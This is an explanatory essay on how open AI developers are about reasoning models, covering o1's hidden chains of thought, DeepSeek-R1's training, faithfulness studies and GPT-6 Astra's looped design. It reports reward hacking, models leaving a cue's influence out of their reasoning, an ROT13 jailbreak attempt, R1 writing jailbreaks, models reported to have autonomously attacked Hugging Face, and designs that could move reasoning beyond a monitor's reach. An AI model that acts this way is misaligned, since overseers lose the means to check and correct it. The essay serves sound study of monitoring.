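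The trigger for the warnings is less certain, because the evidence comes from users' social media posts. One user blamed the phrase "reasoning trace". Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, got a warning in the chat after telling the model *not* to reveal anything about its reasoning trace. PC Gamer took this as strong evidence that OpenAI had banned certain phrases regardless of context, but an overcautious automatic filter would have the same effect. Neither PC Gamer nor Landymore reported that anybody had lost access.

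Even so, the warnings created a problem for outside safety testers, who routinely ask models to explain themselves and try to get round their safeguards. Landymore pointed out that the policy left OpenAI with more of the responsibility for aligning the model and made things harder for red-teamers, who attack models to find their faults.

### How o1 differed from GPT-4

| | GPT-4 report, 2023 | o1 announcement, 2024 |
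|---|---|---|
| Model size | Withheld | Not given |
| Training method | InstructGPT's three steps plus rule-based rewards, without settings | Reinforcement learning on chains of thought |
| Reinforcement learning data | Human comparisons, amount and source withheld | Not described |
| Compute in graphs | Fractions of GPT-4's total | Logarithmic scale without absolute figures |
| Reason for withholding training details | Competition and safety | None |
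| Text written by the model | Visible | Answer visible, reasoning hidden |
| Reason for hiding the text | Does not apply | Monitoring, competition and user experience |

OpenAI justified hiding o1's reasoning with the same two reasons the GPT-4 report gave for secrecy, competition and safety. In the announcement, OpenAI gave no reason for leaving out the training details, and seemed to think it no longer needed one. Since OpenAI repeated the competitive reason within 18 months, the GPT-4 report looks like a precedent for OpenAI's later secrecy, although a company with a valuable new method would have had the same motive without any precedent.

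OpenAI's safety argument for withholding details of GPT-4 in 2023 was about what other people might build with its methods. When it released o1 in 2024, the argument was instead about its ability to supervise its own model. OpenAI also cited user experience, which it had not done for GPT-4.

The most important difference for outsiders is that OpenAI hid part of o1's output. A researcher who saw a strange answer could not check whether the model had misunderstood the question, made a mistake halfway through or considered the right answer and rejected it. The hidden text, which stayed on OpenAI's servers, would often have shown which of these had happened.

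### Deliberative alignment

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI published part of the training method. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains how the company taught its o-series models to follow safety rules. In ordinary RLHF, the rules guide the people or models who label the training data, and the model has to infer them from examples. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. The training has four steps:

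1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives a reasoning model safety-related prompts with the relevant rules inserted in the instructions, and collects the reasoning and answers. It filters these with a reward model that can see the rules, then removes the rules from the instructions.
3. It fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples. Because the rules are no longer in the instructions, the model has to learn to recall them.
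4. It applies reinforcement learning, using the same reward model to score safety.

None of this requires people to write or label answers, whereas InstructGPT's training depended on about 40 contractors.

OpenAI illustrated the result with a sample of o1's reasoning. A user asks how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website so that the police can't find him. He writes the request in ROT13, a code that shifts each letter 13 places, and tells the model to respond without printing the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the request, notes that the user seems to be tricking it, goes through the policy on helping people break the law and decides to refuse. The sample is informative, but OpenAI chose it and cut it in several places.

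o1-preview resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-4o, scoring 0.84 against 0.22 on StrongREJECT, a public set of jailbreak tests. It also answered more of the harmless but suspicious-looking questions in XSTest, another public test (97.6 percent against 92.4), so it had not become safer simply by refusing more. Outsiders could run both tests through the API, unlike OpenAI's private safety tests for GPT-4. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from deliberative alignment, because o1-preview had also learned to reason at length and GPT-4o had not.

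The first step of deliberative alignment is to train a reasoning model, and OpenAI had not explained how to do that. It also did not release the training examples. The idea was still clear enough for others to use once they had reasoning models of their own. Researchers were still working on it in April 2026, when *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) proposed making such models safer by tracing unsafe behaviour back to the base model.

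The method also seems to conflict with OpenAI's reason for hiding the reasoning. In its September announcement, OpenAI wrote that it could not train policy compliance onto the chain of thought. But in the third step of deliberative alignment, it fine-tunes the model on chains of thought that discuss the company's policies. In the safety section of the September announcement, OpenAI also praised "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought".

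The two statements can be partly reconciled. In the full paper, OpenAI's researchers explain that they hid the chain of thought from the reward model during reinforcement learning to avoid encouraging deceptive reasoning. So OpenAI gave o1 examples of reasoning to imitate but did not reward it for having acceptable thoughts. The distinction is sensible, because rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks gives it an incentive to disguise that reasoning. Still, the reasoning was not entirely "unaltered", and readers of the September announcement could not have known which kinds of training OpenAI had applied to it and which it had avoided.

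In March 2025 OpenAI published a study of monitoring reasoning models through their chains of thought. It had described this use in September 2024, so monitoring was not just an excuse for secrecy. Outsiders could try the same approach on other models, but they could not read the reasoning text used in the study, so they could not check whether OpenAI's monitor had classified a particular chain of thought correctly or find out what it had missed. In December 2024 OpenAI had offered safety and security researchers early access to its next models, which would give them more time for testing but not necessarily a view of the reasoning.

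### Guesses about the method

Outsiders tried to work out o1's training method from the announcement, a few samples of its reasoning, its prices and remarks by OpenAI's staff. Nathan Lambert, who led post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, made an early attempt in *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects. He suggested that OpenAI had used a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning and not only the final answer, and that o1 searched as it answered by writing several candidates for each step and keeping the best.

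Lambert's evidence was indirect. The graph of thinking time suggested that OpenAI could control how much the model searched. The price was also high for a model that Lambert thought was no larger than GPT-4o, and generating several candidates at each step would explain that price. However, an OpenAI representative had told developers that o1 was a "model" and "not a system".

Later that autumn, Rush and Ritter's *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling* sorted the possibilities into four "suspects", drawing on published research, conversations with experts and rumours.

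| Suspect | How training would work | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Write many chains of thought, train on those that reach a correct answer | Simple, and has worked before | Inefficient, and may not teach planning or correction |
| Process rewards | Use scores for each step to guide the reasoning, then train on the successes | Guidance along the way is effective | May not be enough for planning |
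| Tree search | Explore many branches, as AlphaZero did in chess, and train on the results | A famous success in games | Complex and costly, and OpenAI's comments pointed away from it |
| Learning to correct | Start from a failed chain, find a correction, train on the whole text | Teaches correction and produces a single model | Complex, with little evidence |

Guess and check can work even when a model usually fails. If the model solves a problem in 5 percent of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, about 96 percent. On average, though, about 61 of the 64 chains of thought would be wasted.

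A process reward uses some of that waste to find out where the reasoning went wrong. One way to score a partial solution is to have the model finish it N times and count the successes:

r = (1/N) Σ Ver(yₙ)

Here yₙ is the answer from the nth attempt, and Ver is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If seven of ten attempts succeed from one point, but only two of ten after the next step, that step was probably a mistake. Running these attempts takes a lot of compute, so developers can train a second model to predict r.

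Tree search also has to decide which branch to explore next. A common rule picks the step with the highest value of

w/n + α √(ln m / n)

where n is the number of times the search has tried the step, w is how many of those tries succeeded, m is the number of visits to the step before it, and α sets how much the search favours unfamiliar branches. Suppose one step has succeeded 12 times out of 20 and another once out of 2. With m at 22 and α at 1, the first step scores 0.99 and the second 1.74, so the search tries the second one again despite its lower success rate. In a game such as chess, there are a limited number of moves to compare. Language allows almost endless next steps, which makes this kind of search much harder.

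In December Lambert reversed his earlier argument. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* argues that OpenAI could have built o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without process rewards or tree search. The graph of accuracy against thinking time no longer seemed to require a way to set how long o1 thought. OpenAI could have asked o1 the same questions many times, sorted the answers by length and plotted the accuracy of each group. Lambert also had some evidence from open research. When his team trained Tülu 3 on checkable answers for longer than was useful, the model began to write things like "wait, let me check that" several times in one answer.

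*o1 a technical primer*, another attempt to explain the model, also guesses that much of the reward came from automatic checks, because o1 improved most in subjects like mathematics and code. OpenAI's comparison fits this, since people strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics and programming but did not prefer it for some language tasks.

None of this settled the question, and the same month *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) still listed search as one of four main components in its roadmap for reproducing o1. Other researchers had already spent time building systems on that assumption. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) describes four attempts, made in the first weeks after the release, to construct long chains of thought like o1's. The main attempt combined a process reward model with a tree of reasoning steps. The project's second paper proposed a 100-point scale for rating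 how transparent such replications were.

Whether OpenAI rewarded individual steps or only the final answer matters for alignment as well as for copying o1. If it rewarded steps, the model might have learned to write steps that score well, which would make its chain of thought less trustworthy to a monitor. If it rewarded only the final answer, training put less pressure on the reasoning to look good, but also didn't directly reward honesty. Raschka notes in *State of LLM reasoning and inference scaling* that the Chinese company DeepSeek listed process reward models and tree search among its "unsuccessful attempts" when it described its reasoning model R1 in 2025. That made the simpler explanation of o1 more plausible but didn't show what OpenAI had done.

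### What OpenAI shows now

OpenAI still hides the raw reasoning of the models it hosts. As of June 2026, according to its developer guide *Reasoning models*, customers can request a summary of the reasoning, though some may first have to verify their organisation. They can also see how many reasoning tokens a model used, and receive the reasoning in encrypted form to send back so the model can continue. In one example from the guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are hidden reasoning.

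Another example shows why a summary is a poor substitute for the reasoning itself. Asked for the capital of France, the model replies in one short sentence. According to the summary of its reasoning, it considered adding "just a hint of that charm" for which Paris is known. A reader cannot tell whether the model considered this or the summariser embellished its reasoning.

The amount of detail in the reasoning summaries also depends on the product. In July 2026, a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (which shares its name with the older models), complained in the forum thread *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries* that the summaries had disappeared. After a partial fix, someone gave the same model a coin-weighing puzzle through both Codex and the paid API. Codex returned five headings, while the API returned whole paragraphs.

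OpenAI does show raw reasoning for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers how to pass the reasoning on to users and adds that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this "for the time being". So the company can accept the risk of people seeing unpolished reasoning from at least some models. Competition better explains why it treats its hosted models differently, since anyone who wants to copy gpt-oss can download it.

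By autumn 2026, OpenAI was describing the copying of its models as a safety problem in itself. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September, warns that extracted reasoning can expose information withheld from the final answer and help others reproduce a model's abilities. In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* added cyber safety and national security to the reasons for protecting exact reasoning. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that when OpenAI trained smaller models on coding and defensive security tasks, those that learned from exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries. OpenAI also reported that attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models, and 0.2 percent of the time against the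 later GPT-6.2 Astra.

The experiment supports OpenAI's case for secrecy, but it is also evidence that the summaries omit something useful. O'Shei objects that people who run AI agents need the missing detail for their safety, because the chain of thought, though not always reliable, is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following orders. Reading it may let someone stop the agent before it deletes anything.

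## DeepSeek-R1 in 2025: a published method for reasoning models

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a rival to OpenAI's o1, on 20 January 2025, while outsiders were still guessing how OpenAI had trained o1. R1 did about as well as o1 on mathematics and competitive programming. DeepSeek let anyone download the weights, showed users the full chain of thought and described the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). That September, *Nature* published a revised version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Its supplement adds many of the training settings and a description of the data.

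### Rewards for answers a computer can check

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. DeepSeek had pretrained this base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active weight per token, pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Outsiders can't make the same estimate for o1.

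InstructGPT's training began with answers written by people. DeepSeek skipped that stage for R1-Zero because it suspected that human examples would keep the model from finding better ways to reason. It gave the model questions with checkable answers and told it to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A program rewarded correct answers and proper use of the tags. For mathematics, the program compared the answer with a known one, and for code, it ran tests. The content of the reasoning had no direct effect on the reward. DeepSeek avoided trained reward models here because it had found that models learn to exploit them during long training.

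On the 2024 AIME mathematics exam, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent during training. It reached 86.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts. Its reasoning also grew longer. Words such as "mistake", "however" and "check" became five to seven times as common, and use of "wait", which the model had hardly used at first, rose sharply after step 8,000.

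DeepSeek presents this as a strategy the model developed by itself, but its own account suggests the model had some help. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, and both accuracy and length rose sharply. DeepSeek also acknowledges that the base model's pretraining text already contained a great deal of worked reasoning. Reinforcement learning may have made an existing behavior much more common rather than created a new one.

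### Group relative policy optimization

PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, normally needs a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. This is hard for long reasoning, because the model may later take back what it wrote. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers had published in 2024, compares several answers to the same question instead. The model writes a group of G answers, a program scores each one, and GRPO turns the scores into advantages:

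A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes four answers, all with the right tags, and only one is correct. The correct answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. (The reward for the tags adds the same amount to all four, so subtracting the mean removes it.) The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The advantages are

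correct answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73

each wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

If three of the four answers had been correct, each correct answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58, because a correct answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers in the group are correct. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, the rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from the question.

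Training then maximises

objective(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ min( ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ]

where ρ_i is the probability the model now gives to answer i, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, the correct answer in the example earns nothing extra once it has become 1.2 times as likely, which keeps each update small.

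The last term is a KL penalty like InstructGPT's. OpenAI measured drift from one fixed model, but every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference model, π_ref, with the latest version of the model in training. The penalty therefore slowed R1-Zero's drift without limiting its total drift.

DeepSeek's evidence for preferring GRPO to PPO is mostly about the resources needed for training. In a test on a model with 16 billion weights, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings but nearly as well once DeepSeek had tuned it.

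### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make a model that people would want to use, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand "cold-start" examples, which were correct solutions by R1-Zero that people and another model had rewritten in a conversational style.
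2. It applied reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for keeping the reasoning in one language.
3. It fine-tuned the base model on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning problems that the model from the second stage had mostly solved correctly, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
4. It ran 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning and added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness in the last 400.

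| | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (answers preferred by an AI judge) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The later stages improved instruction-following and a judge's ratings much more than mathematics, and R1 never regained R1-Zero's score on graduate-level science. DeepSeek kept the preference training short because longer runs led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward model's scores kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming. AlpacaFarm had measured the same over-optimisation in small models.

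R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME, against 79.2 for o1, and 97.3 percent on another set of mathematics problems, against 96.4. It scored lower than o1 on GPQA (71.5 against 75.7) and much lower on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts (30.1 against 47.0). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because the API is hard to reach from mainland China, so the test conditions may have differed. DeepSeek estimated that training R1-Zero and R1 cost $294,000 in chip rental, not counting the base model.

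Because DeepSeek published how it trained R1, researchers who read the model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour can take two details into account. First, R1 often writes "I", while R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek attributes this conversational style to its own engineering and warns that it may lead users to trust the model too much. Second, the harmlessness reward covered the reasoning as well as the answer, while the helpfulness reward covered only the final answer. Applying the harmlessness reward to the reasoning gives a model some incentive to keep harmful thoughts out of it, and OpenAI had said it avoided this kind of pressure on o1.

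### The failed attempts and the guesses about o1

DeepSeek also explained why process reward models and tree search had not worked for it. With process rewards, it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether that step was correct. Models labelled the steps unreliably, and people could not label enough of them. The reward model was also prone to reward hacking. It was useful for picking the best of several answers, but during large-scale training the benefit didn't justify the extra compute.

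When DeepSeek tried tree search, it had to limit how many continuations the model could explore from each point, and the model then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also relied on a second network to judge unfinished answers, and DeepSeek could not train one accurate enough for the model to keep improving.

Both methods had been part of Nathan Lambert's first guess about o1. His revised guess, large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable answers, is close to what DeepSeek did. R1-Zero's training also resembles Rush and Ritter's "guess and check", but it is less wasteful than they feared. GRPO gives wrong answers negative advantages, so the model learns from them too. R1-Zero also learned to stop and correct itself, which Rush and Ritter had doubted a model could learn this way.

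R1 shows that a simple method was enough to match o1 on several tests, but it doesn't show that OpenAI used one. DeepSeek cautions that its failures with other approaches, such as process rewards, don't prove that those approaches can't work. Plain reinforcement learning had also failed in its early experiments on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, which repeated themselves as their answers got longer. If the successful method depended that much on the base model, process rewards might have worked for OpenAI with a different base model.

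R1 may also have benefited from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by those models, though it says it did not add such text on purpose. The base model's knowledge cutoff is July 2024, two months before o1's release, so the answers probably came from earlier models.

### What DeepSeek withheld, and how others filled the gaps

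DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and R1-Zero, along with six smaller models that it had fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples. It also released code for running the models and a sample of the data, but not the full training data or the training code. A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum thread *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?* concluded that R1 did not meet the organisation's definition of open-source AI, and called the missing data-processing and training code the "secret sauce".

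The first version of the paper also left out most of the settings. In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong described the consequences in *DAPO* (2025). They applied ordinary GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba, and scored 30 on the AIME. DeepSeek had reported 47 with the same base model. The team suspected that DeepSeek had omitted important details, and found its own ways to close the gap:

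| Change, added in this order | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalise answers gradually as they approach the length limit | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight, so long answers count for more | 42 |
| Replace questions whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50 |

The clipping limit explains a problem the DAPO team calls entropy collapse, in which the model's answers to a question become nearly identical. With ε at 0.2, the usual value, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one update. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. The limit therefore keeps rare tokens rare without restraining common ones. When the team raised the upper limit to 0.28, the model's answers became more varied again. Janus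 had asked in 2022 whether reinforcement learning narrows a model's answers. Here outsiders could observe the narrowing and change the setting responsible, although the training used mathematics problems rather than human preferences.

DeepSeek later disclosed that it had set ε to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, and described the setting as crucial. At that value, an answer could become 11 times as likely before the limit applied. A reader of the January paper who used the standard 0.2 would not have known that DeepSeek's value was much higher.

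DeepSeek trained on its own questions, so the gap between 30 and 47 can't be attributed entirely to what it left out of its recipe. The DAPO team published its code and a set of 17,000 mathematics questions, so others could start from a working system. Hugging Face's *open r1* repository offers training scripts and datasets of reasoning copied from R1, with commands for a single machine with eight graphics processors. Nobody could lawfully have built the same datasets from o1, because OpenAI hid the model's reasoning and its terms forbid using the output to train competing models.

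The *Nature* supplement filled some of the gaps. It lists about 80,000 questions for the reasoning part of the reinforcement learning, including 26,000 in mathematics and 17,000 in programming. That total is hard to reconcile with R1-Zero's training, which ran for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step. DeepSeek describes this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions. The list may describe a later version of the dataset, but outsiders can't check without the data.

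DeepSeek also let outside scientists examine its models for the *Nature* paper, which is rare for an AI company, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers*. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), a researcher named Sun calls R1 "quite influential" in that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models.

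### Does the written reasoning reflect what drives the answer?

OpenAI's plan to monitor o1 depended on its chain of thought being faithful. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested faithfulness in three reasoning models whose chains of thought they could read. They asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. When the cue made a model switch to the suggested answer, they used another model to judge whether the chain of thought described the cue as an influence on the answer, and a mention of the professor alone did not count.

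R1's responses acknowledged the professor's influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base. The rate was 47 percent for Alibaba's reasoning model and 68 percent for Google's, and no ordinary model exceeded 13 percent. R1's responses acknowledged other cues less often, such as a black square marking the suggested option (25 percent). When a user asked "Are you sure?", hardly any model's response gave the question as the reason for a changed answer.

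Chua and Evans drew a possible explanation from DeepSeek's training method. R1's main reward depended on the final answer, whereas ordinary chat models are trained with reward models that score everything they write. If those reward models give low scores to admissions such as "I should respect the professor's choice", training will remove them. Chua and Evans couldn't get the real reward models, so they used GPT-4o to rate pairs of responses that gave the same answer. GPT-4o rated the response that hid the cue's influence higher between 63 and 71 percent of the time, depending on which model had written the responses. This evidence is indirect, and R1's harmlessness reward complicates it, though Chua and Evans thought that reward was a small part of the training.

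The main experiment needed only readable reasoning, and the researchers ran it on Google's closed model as well as the open ones. But DeepSeek's disclosures made the comparison cleaner, because the researchers knew that R1 and V3 shared a base model and could only suspect the same of Google's pair.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting a cue. They wrote 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both. It compared hemispheres for the first question, but for the second it argued that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of one another.

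The team asked each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error fitted a general bias towards yes or no. R1 was unfaithful on 0.37 percent of pairs, or about 18. The highest rate was 13.49 percent, for GPT-4o mini, and the lowest was 0.04 percent, for a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Earlier drafts reported rates from 3.2 to 19.6 percent, which fell after the researchers removed ambiguous questions. Some of the remaining cases could be failures of memory, since a model may recall different facts when the wording changes. But in a typical model, about 18 percent of the unfaithful pairs used the same facts and changed only the argument.

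A second experiment used 215 problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. The researchers searched correct solutions for illogical steps that the model presented as sound. In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking tried a single example, then claimed that "careful examination" had ruled out every other case. Reasoning models took such shortcuts less often than ordinary models from the same companies. The main results again needed only readable text. Open weights helped with a further test, which found signs of the yes-or-no bias in a model's activations before it began reasoning.

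Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published a third study that spring, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They also compared answers with and without a hint, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Their figure for R1 was 39 percent, according to *Lie to Me* (2026). That paper reported 74.8 percent for R1 in its own test of 12 open-weight reasoning models, and Chua and Evans had found 59 percent. The three results differ widely, but so did the hints, questions and judging rules, so none of them is a general measure of R1's honesty. Chen and colleagues, like the researchers in the other two studies, needed R1's readable reasoning but not its training method.

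### Newer tests and gpt-oss

Later work questions what it means when a model's reasoning omits a hint it used. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that models often use a hint silently when it gives the answer directly, but are more likely to mention one that takes working out, such as an equation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, since any explanation leaves something out. Its experiments used ordinary chat models with 3 billion to 8 billion weights, so the argument may not carry over to R1. Whether or not the reasoning counts as faithful, the omission matters to a monitor if the omitted part would have revealed misbehaviour.

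Another problem with planted hints is that they leave little to measure when models seldom use them, as Anthropic has reported of its newer models. *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) instead uses experiments that change a prompt and check whether the model's explanation fits the result. These experiments revealed many more cases of unfaithful reasoning. In one, the model falsely attributed its choice of a cartoon to the show's popularity. In others, the reasoning gave no false reason but left out something important. The researchers also tested whether interpretability tools, which examine a model's activations, would help to predict the behaviour of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The tools require access to the model's weights, but on this task they did no better than reading the transcript.

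In August 2025, 11 months after o1, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first reasoning model that outsiders could inspect and retrain. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, a study of R1's reasoning first published in April 2025, later added a comparison with gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3. In all three models, correct chains of thought tended to be shorter than incorrect ones. The study also found that R1 gave harmful information more readily than DeepSeek-V3 and could write jailbreaks for other models.

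Evidence from gpt-oss applies to o1 only if OpenAI trained the two in similar ways, and OpenAI has not published enough about either to establish that. Researchers had been working with R1 for more than six months when gpt-oss came out, so the new models gave them another system to compare in research that was already under way.

### How long outsiders waited

| Work | First published | Months after o1-preview | What its main results required |
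|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | January 2025 | 4 | Readable reasoning |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | March 2025 | 6 | Readable reasoning |
| *DAPO* | March 2025 | 6 | DeepSeek's recipe and an open base model |
| Chen and colleagues | April 2025 | 7 | Readable reasoning |
| *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* | April 2025 | 7 | Readable reasoning |

Chua and Evans posted the first version of their paper a few days before R1 came out. It covered only the models from Alibaba and Google, and they added R1 later. Research on the faithfulness of reasoning models therefore began without DeepSeek's training method or weights, as soon as a company let people read its model's reasoning.

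AlpacaFarm and DPO came 14 months after the InstructGPT paper, while the first study of this kind came only four months after o1, even though OpenAI had explained o1 much less. The comparison is rough, because the field had grown and a test that needs only questions and answers is quicker to run than a new training method is to develop. But it suggests that in both cases researchers were waiting mainly for a model they could use. DeepSeek's published method was more important for the next step, explaining why some models are more open about their reasoning than others.

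## GPT-6 Astra in 2026: an undisclosed design measured against GPT-4

Studies of written reasoning are useful only while models have to write their reasoning down. On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model but would make it reveal less of its "thinking". The technique, known as recurrent depth or a looped transformer, sends text through the same layers more than once. Hashim's *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026) notes that the claim came from one anonymous source and that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny it.

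### Reusing layers

In an ordinary transformer, each token passes once through a stack of layers before the model writes the next one. The top layer's result can get back to the bottom layer only as a written token, so the number of layers limits how many steps the model can perform in sequence before it must write something. Researchers call this limit serial depth. If a problem needs more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results, which a monitor can read.

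Looping raises the limit without adding weights:

depth = layers used once + (layers in the loop × number of passes)

Raschka's example is Nanbeige 4.2, a small open-weight model that runs a stack of 22 layers twice. Each token passes through 44 layers, but the model stores the weights of only 22, which saves memory but takes almost twice as much computation as a single pass. Nanbeige's developers found that more than two passes slowed training for hardly any gain. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. Savings that large must come from comparisons with bigger models, since looping a given stack adds computation.

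Suppose a problem takes 200 sequential steps and each layer can do one of them. A 50-layer model would have to write down at least three intermediate results before its answer. If it ran its layers twice, it would need to write down only one, and with four passes it wouldn't need to write down any. Real layers don't divide up work so neatly, but this is how extra depth could move reasoning out of readable text.

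Raschka objects that looping doesn't by itself hide a chain of thought. It adds computation between one token and the next, as ordinary layers do, and a larger model would also need to write less. On this view, The Information may have misunderstood the technique or had a different one in mind.

### What researchers had asked developers to report

A year earlier, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations had jointly warned that readable reasoning could be lost. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called such reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect what a model is doing. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the paper also asked developers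 to evaluate and report monitorability, and under the European Union's code of practice they report it to the EU's AI Office. Outside researchers learn what such a filing contains only if somebody publishes it.

Pachocki and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, were among the paper's authors. Greenblatt became one of the leading critics of Astra's reported design. The paper cited the research describing a technique similar to the one The Information attributed to Astra.

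Outsiders had a recent reason to care about legible reasoning. In July 2026 several OpenAI models had autonomously attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Kahn reports that the models' chains of thought were among the few ways to work out what had happened. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Parv Mahajan, who took part in an independent investigation, as calling legible reasoning "extremely useful" to that work. The investigators had access that most outside researchers lack, but that access would have been much less useful if the models had not needed to write their reasoning down.

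### "Within a factor of two of GPT-4"

About four hours after the story appeared, Pachocki replied on X that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He wrote that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". A computation graph shows which calculations depend on the results of others, and its depth is the length of its longest chain of dependent calculations.

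OpenAI had never published GPT-4's depth. If D is that depth, Pachocki's statement means

D/2 ≤ depth of Astra ≤ 2D

and readers have to supply D themselves. The table tries four values, counting depth in layers. The last column assumes, purely for illustration, that Astra consists of one 32-layer stack that it runs repeatedly.

| Assumed layers in GPT-4 | Reason for trying this value | Possible depth of Astra | Most passes through 32 layers |
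|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A shallow, wide design | 30 to 120 | 3 |
| 96 | Same as GPT-3 | 48 to 192 | 6 |
| 118 | Same as Google's PaLM | 59 to 236 | 7 |
| 192 | Twice GPT-3 | 96 to 384 | 12 |

OpenAI published a ratio but withheld the number outsiders would need to convert it into an absolute amount, as it had with the compute graphs in the GPT-4 report.

For any plausible value of D, the ratio still rules out a model that makes a hundred passes before each token, the possibility that had alarmed people most. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report "very bad if true". He later called Pachocki's clarification "great news" because the increase in depth seemed minor.

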